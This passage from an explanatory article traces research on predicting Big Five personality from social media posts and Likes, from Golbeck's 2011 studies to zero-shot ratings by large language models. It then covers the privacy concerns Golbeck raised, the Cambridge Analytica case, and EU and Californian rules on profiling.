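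Golbeck's and Kosinski's models had to learn from people whose personality scores were already known. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, can rate personality without this training because it has learned to predict words from an enormous amount of text, much of which describes how people behave and what they are like. Researchers can give it someone's posts and ask it to rate each trait. Computer scientists call this zero-shot prediction, because the model sees no examples of posts paired with test scores. Researchers still need such pairs to check the model's ratings.

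In *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users* (2023), Peters and Matz ran an early test of personality prediction with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, using data from 1,000 myPersonality users. They gave the models each person's last 200 status updates in batches of 20, asked for ratings from 1 to 5, and averaged the answers. At about 17 words per update, the models read some 3,400 words per person, about 80 times as many as in Golbeck's Facebook study. The ratings correlated with the users' own scores at 0.27 on average for GPT-3.5 and 0.31 for GPT-4, or 0.29 overall. Peters and Matz compare this with an average of 0.37 for an earlier model that other researchers trained specifically for the task.

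The ratings had smaller errors for women than for men on several traits, though GPT-4's errors on extraversion were larger for women. GPT-3.5 also made smaller errors for younger people on openness and conscientiousness, while GPT-4 showed no age difference. The correlations within each group did not differ significantly, so the models ranked men about as well as women despite the larger errors in men's scores.

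Later results vary widely. According to *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026), Piastra and Catellani obtained correlations of about 0.25 to 0.40 with ChatGPT-4, and the model's stated confidence did not predict its accuracy well. According to 360info, they used more than 2,400 student essays and the posts of nearly 300 users of X (formerly Twitter). *Mind Reading or Misreading?* (2025) reviews an experiment in which people talked to a chatbot. The correlations averaged about 0.45 when the chatbot's task was to assess personality and were lowest when it acted as an ordinary assistant. The review also covers a study of Chinese counselling sessions, with correlations of 0.3 to 0.5, and another study with mostly zero or negative correlations.

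*Inverse Theory of Mind Modeling for Content Recommendation* (2026) also reports a negative result. A language model estimated the traits of 46 people from profiles of them, and its direct estimates tended to be higher for people who scored lower. The researchers attribute this to stereotyping, in which the model defaults to a familiar type of person when the evidence is ambiguous. Combining several interpretations of the same person made the correlation positive. With only 46 people, chance can easily produce correlations of up to about 0.29 in either direction.

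Di Cursi and colleagues tested their predictions against a baseline that Golbeck's 2011 Facebook paper lacked. They gave four language models the posts of myPersonality users and had each model fill in a 60-question Big Five questionnaire as if it were that user. They compared the results with the models' answers without posts and with values drawn from the general population. The posts did not consistently improve the predictions, and neither did adding more text. The models were most accurate for people with moderate scores and often rated people with extreme scores near the centre.

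This does not contradict the correlation of 0.31 that Peters and Matz found for GPT-4. By the earlier formula, a correlation that size lowers the average error by only about 5%, and that gain disappears if the predictions are slightly too high or too low overall. But GPT-4 dates from March 2023, so neither test is good evidence about the models of late 2026.

Training still seems to help. In *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, agreement with self-reports rose as researchers adapted the models more closely to the task, and zero-shot models did worst. The main gain from language models so far is convenience, because anyone with a chatbot can now attempt personality predictions that once required thousands of completed questionnaires.

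### What the scores measure

From the 2011 models to ChatGPT, researchers have mostly judged accuracy by agreement with questionnaires, which have faults of their own. One is the reference-group effect, in which people judge themselves against those around them. In an example from the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017), an introvert with even quieter friends may call himself an extravert. A model that uses only his Likes might correctly rate him as an introvert, but this would count as an error because it disagrees with his questionnaire.

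So an imperfect correlation does not always mean the prediction is bad. But questionnaire error can't fully explain correlations this low. Marengo and Montag note that two different short Big Five questionnaires typically correlate at about 0.75, while the average correlation they found for predictions from Facebook was 0.34. Squaring the correlations gives the share of variation that two measures have in common. Two questionnaires share 56%, but a questionnaire and a prediction share 12%, which is too little to treat their scores as interchangeable, even if both are called "extraversion".

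Studies that agree on one platform may not agree on another. The Twitter-based method, for example, performed poorly on GitHub comments. Panfilova and Turdakov report that the links between personality and online behaviour differ between platforms and countries, so they built separate models for 1,358 users of the Russian network VK. Much of the evidence from Facebook also comes from posts and Likes that are now at least 14 years old.

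Supporters of these methods can reply that the scores predict more than questionnaire answers. In Youyou and colleagues' study, the computer's personality scores predicted substance use, political attitudes and physical health better than friends' ratings did, and for some outcomes better than people's own scores. In *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*, Wright and colleagues (2026) used language models to rate people from what they wrote or said about their thoughts and daily lives. According to the University of Michigan's *Say what’s on your mind, and AI can tell*, those ratings predicted people's emotions, stress and social behaviour, and whether they had received a mental health diagnosis.

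These findings show that the scores contain information about people's lives, but it is less clear that the information is about personality. Kosinski's team could tell Democrats from Republicans by their Likes without using a personality score. An "openness" score calculated from the same Likes may predict political attitudes simply because it contains some of that political information. Likewise, someone who talks about a stressful week may receive a high neuroticism rating and also report a lot of stress, whatever their usual temperament. A stricter test would calculate the scores from one source, such as Likes, and check whether they predict behaviour recorded elsewhere better than the Likes themselves do.

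## What did the studies mean for privacy, and how did Golbeck come to speak about it?

### Permission to see a profile

In the 2011 Facebook paper, Golbeck and her colleagues present it as a benefit that websites and advertisers could learn people's personalities "without the burden of tests". In the abstract of the Twitter paper, they say they will discuss what the results mean for design, but they do not mention risk.

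But a questionnaire also shows people that somebody wants to measure their personality, so they can refuse. Software that estimates personality scores from a profile takes away that choice. Someone who lets others see a list of favourite books has not agreed to have their neuroticism estimated, and may never learn that anyone has done it. The volunteers of 2011 had at least taken a personality test, which hinted at what was being measured, but customers of the websites that Golbeck's team had in mind would not get even that hint.

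Quercia and colleagues, Cambridge researchers who spoke at the same conference as Golbeck's team, suggested in their abstract that predicting personality could extend existing research on privacy in social media.

Golbeck and colleagues call their Facebook data public, which is only partly right. Anyone can read the tweets of an open Twitter account, but the Facebook application needed a participant's permission to run, and it collected details including birthday, religion, relationship status and hometown. To estimate network density, it also checked which of a participant's friends knew one another. It checked up to 2,000 pairs of friends for each of 279 participants, or as many as 558,000 pairs in all. The intrusion was slight, since the team used the results only for that estimate, but one participant's permission was enough to release information about friends who did not have to install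 or agree to anything.

Leaving parts of a profile empty gave limited protection, since a blank field became a feature too.

### From a hiring tool to a warning

Employers were already looking at applicants' profiles when the Facebook paper came out. *Hiring by online profile* (Fradera, 2011) reports that 45% of 2,600 hiring managers polled in 2009 had done so. RareJob's *Facebook Can Reveal a Person's Personality* (2011), a lesson for learners of English, retells May 2011 news coverage of Golbeck's study. In the lesson's version, Golbeck claims that companies could stop using personality tests because they could get to know applicants from their profiles alone.

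That is weak evidence of what she thought, because the same lesson misreports her average error of 11%. It states that a profile reveals about 10% of a person's test score, which is nearly the opposite. It may also have misreported her view of hiring.

In 2013, hiring was Golbeck's standard example of what could go wrong. In her TEDx talk that year, *Your social media "likes" expose more than you think*, she joked that if she got bored with being a professor, she would start a company that predicted how well people work in teams and whether they use drugs or drink too much, and would sell reports of these predictions to employers. She said she could start the next day, and the people in the reports would have no control over it.

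The talk's best-known example came from Kosinski's study of Likes, published earlier that year. That study had also moved the subject from personality scores to matters such as sexual orientation and drug use, where the possible harm is easier to see.

### Why a Like for curly fries can count as a sign of intelligence

Golbeck began with a story from *Forbes* about the retailer Target, which had sent a teenage girl coupons for baby products before her parents knew she was pregnant. The company calculated a pregnancy score from purchases such as extra vitamins or a handbag large enough to hold nappies. The anecdote proves little by itself, but it illustrates her main point. A shop assistant would learn nothing from either purchase, because the pattern is informative only when a company compares it with the purchases of thousands of other customers.

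She then explained Kosinski's finding about curly fries by combining two ideas from research on social networks. One is homophily, the tendency of people to have friends who resemble them. The other is that Likes spread from friend to friend, much as a cold does. If one of the first people to like the page happened to be clever, the friends who saw it and liked it next were probably cleverer than average too. After many such steps, liking the page would be correlated with intelligence, even though curly fries have nothing to do with intelligence.

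Golbeck offered this as a hypothesis, and neither the talk nor Kosinski's paper tests it, though it is plausible. If the link is an accident of who saw the page first, it should weaken as the page reaches other circles, including people who like it because they heard the talk, although Golbeck did not draw this conclusion. A company relying on such links would have to keep checking them against new test scores.

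The hypothesis means that users can't rely on common sense to judge what they reveal. In an interview with the psychologist David Van Nuys, *The Erosion of Privacy on the Social Web* (2014), Golbeck pointed out that a job-seeker can see why liking a page called "I hate my boss" is unwise, but to see what liking curly fries reveals, they would have to know what everyone else who liked that page has in common. In a joint interview with the economist Alessandro Acquisti, TED's *What are you revealing online?* (2014), she gave two more examples. Software can use how often people write "I" or "we", which hardly anyone monitors. Two students at MIT had also inferred people's sexual orientation from what their friends disclosed, which exposed even those who had said nothing about it.

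In the talk, Golbeck did not clearly separate her own results from other people's. She said that "in my lab and with colleagues" she could predict political preference, personality, gender, sexual orientation, religion, age, intelligence, and how much people trust those they know, and that "we can do all of this really well". She credited the curly fries result to a study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* without naming Kosinski and his co-authors. Her 2023 curriculum vitae lists journal articles on trust and on the political preferences of Twitter users, besides her work on personality. None of the journal articles is about predicting sexual orientation, religion or intelligence, but Kosinski's team studied all three. Her claim to predict personality "accurately" is supported only as far as the 2011 figures support it.

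### Which remedies did she propose?

In 2013 Golbeck thought that legislation would probably work best but doubted that Congress would study the subject and pass a law. She also expected little from social media companies, since most of them depend on their users' data for income and would have to give up control of it. She put her hopes in science. Researchers could use the same methods that predict traits to warn users, as they click, that a Like makes it easier to predict whether they take drugs. Encryption could let users share posts with chosen friends without Facebook being able to read them. When people objected that her own methods would then fail, she answered that this would be a success, because her aim was to improve how people interact online.

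Other researchers were working on similar tools. At IBM, Zhou and Yang worked on a study of 256 people that tested traits derived from their tweets and asked for their opinions on using and sharing the results. Both then helped to design VeilMe (2015), an interactive tool for setting the privacy of such traits. *Raising Awareness of Conveyed Personality In Social Media Traces* (2017) also addresses what people's posts convey about them. These tools can inform users and let them hide the scores the tools calculate, but they can't stop another company from calculating its own score from the same posts.

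Acquisti explained another weakness of warnings in the TED interview. Nobody can say today what a Like will reveal in five or ten years, because researchers keep finding new inferences. Even accurate notices wear off quickly. In one of his experiments, a 15-second delay between telling people how he would use their data and asking them for it made the notice ineffective, although they still remembered it.

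Golbeck's team showed some participants Facebook's privacy policy and others *Take This Lollipop*, an interactive horror film in which a stalker studies the viewer's own profile. The film taught people more than the policy did about what applications could see. Golbeck had set her own privacy controls as tightly as she could, and was surprised by how much the film still obtained. She conceded that it exaggerates the danger.

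By 2014 she was emphasizing law more. She told Van Nuys that her goal was to get people outraged enough to demand control of their data, and in the TED interview she called a legal solution the only one. That spring she also joined a panel on the opportunities and risks of discovering personality traits from social media at CHI, the conference where she had presented the Facebook study.

She continued to support the research and its uses. She told TED that she sometimes felt as if she were working on the Manhattan Project, but that with very few exceptions the science was worth doing. She defended personalised advertising to Van Nuys, complaining that advertisers who knew she was 37, single and female showed her ads for dating sites and fertility treatments when she would rather see shoes. In that answer she kept her 2011 proposals but added that people should be able to refuse.

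To protect her own privacy, Golbeck had deleted some 30,000 posts, Likes and photographs from Facebook, which took about two weeks. Every week she also removed almost everything more than three weeks old. This should make her harder to profile, since predictions improve with more data, but deletion does not remove copies that others have already made.

Golbeck kept speaking on the subject. Her curriculum vitae lists keynotes on behaviour prediction, artificial intelligence and privacy in 2017 and on personal data in 2018. It also lists studies she co-wrote, from 2021 and 2022, that used machine learning to examine narcissistic leaders and their followers.

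### Does it matter if the predictions are weak?

Golbeck's warnings can hold even if the predictions are poor, because a prediction can be valuable to the company making it and still be unreliable for the person concerned. PsyPost's *Can a 140 character tweet reveal psychopathic tendencies* reports that the Online Privacy Foundation found significant links between personality and Facebook activity but judged them too weak for acceptably accurate prediction. The same article also quotes a call for policies against this kind of inference, which is compatible with that finding.

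In later research, the correlation between predicted and actual extraversion averaged about 0.3. If scores follow a bell curve, a guess based on such a prediction about whether someone is above or below average will be right about 60% of the time, against 50% for a coin toss. That is useless for judging an applicant. But if an advertiser with a million users picks the 100,000 with the highest predicted scores, about 70,000 of them will be above average, compared with 50,000 in a random selection, and the advertiser loses almost nothing on the other 30,000.

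When an employer relies on a wrong prediction, the applicant suffers for it. Golbeck told Van Nuys that some predictions are right only 75% of the time, and that she should not have to prove she was not a drug user because an algorithm got it wrong. A model with that accuracy can be wrong about most of the people it flags. If 100 of 1,000 applicants use drugs, and the model is right about 75% of users and 75% of non-users, it flags 75 users and 225 non-users.

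Golbeck had run the Twitter account of Van Nuys's podcast through one of her tools, which gave him an extremely high score for worry. During the interview, he said he used the account only to announce his interviews. She suggested that the titles contained words about anxiety, and he pointed out that the current one was about the erosion of privacy. He added that his wife might agree with the score. Even so, a tool that estimates a presenter's feelings from his programme's titles would be right only by luck.

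The best-known field evidence on personality-matched advertising comes from Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2017), in *Psychological targeting as an effective approach to digital mass persuasion*. Facebook did not let advertisers target people by personality, so the researchers targeted them by Likes associated with high or low extraversion or openness. Across three campaigns that reached more than 3.5 million people, advertisements matched to the trait drew up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases than mismatched or general ones. In the campaign for a beauty retailer, about 3.1 million people saw the advertisements and only 390, or about one in 8,000, bought something.

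Eckles, Gordon and Johnson (2018) objected that Facebook had not assigned the advertisements at random. Facebook shows each advertisement to the people its software predicts will respond, so the users who saw a matched version may have differed from those who saw a mismatched one. This selection, rather than the match with personality, could therefore explain some or all of the difference in sales.

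### Cambridge Analytica

The political consultancy Cambridge Analytica made the issue famous in 2018. According to the US Federal Trade Commission, the researcher Aleksandr Kogan ran a Facebook application that gave users a personality questionnaire and falsely told them it would not collect their names or other identifying information. About 250,000 to 270,000 Americans used it, and it also collected data on 50 to 65 million of their friends. Kogan estimated personality scores from Likes, and Cambridge Analytica matched the scores with US voter records.

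Britain's Information Commissioner's Office reported in 2020 that the company's models had some success on the people whose data had trained them but were probably much less accurate for anyone else. Some of the company's own staff were sceptical. Neither regulator established that the company's targeting changed any votes.

The Federal Trade Commission traced Cambridge Analytica's method to University of Cambridge research on Facebook Likes, and there is no evidence that the company used Golbeck's papers. Facebook allowed both Golbeck's and Kogan's applications to collect data about participants' friends through the participants. Golbeck's team took only the links between friends, while Kogan took the friends' profile data and used it to score their personalities.

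### The rules at the end of 2026

Facebook closed that route before the scandal broke. It announced in 2014 that apps would lose access to data about users' friends, and existing apps lost it in 2015. Twitter ended free access to its data for developers in 2023. These limits would make the 2011 studies harder to repeat today, but they do not apply to the platforms themselves, which hold all the data. They also do little to stop someone from copying a person's posts into a language model and asking for a personality rating.

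European law covers inferences about people as well as the data behind them. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, defines profiling as automated processing that evaluates personal aspects of someone, such as their interests, reliability or behaviour. A company needs a legal basis for profiling and may not freely reuse data for a purpose incompatible with the original one. These rules address the problem that people who show a profile have not thereby agreed to be scored. In the TED interview, Acquisti had said that American policy, which relied on notices and user control, lacked limits on the purpose and use of data.

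People can also object to profiling for direct marketing, and the company must then stop. They have a right not to face decisions with serious effects that a computer makes alone, with some exceptions, such as when they explicitly consent. The GDPR gives special protection to data about political opinions and sexual orientation, though not personality. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that this protection extends to data that reveal such things indirectly, so a model like Kosinski's can fall under the stricter rules even if it uses only Likes.

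Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned using only profiling or personality traits to predict whether someone will commit a crime. It also bans scoring people on their behaviour or predicted personality when this leads to unjustified treatment or to harm in an unrelated setting. Software that profiles job applicants is legal but counts as high-risk, so the company that Golbeck imagined would have to document the software's accuracy and allow for human oversight. The EU has postponed those duties to December 2027. The high-risk list does not include matching ordinary advertisements to personality.

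California's privacy law counts inferences about a person's psychological trends, intelligence and aptitudes as personal information. Residents can ask the larger businesses it covers to disclose these inferences, and job applicants have had the same right since 2023.
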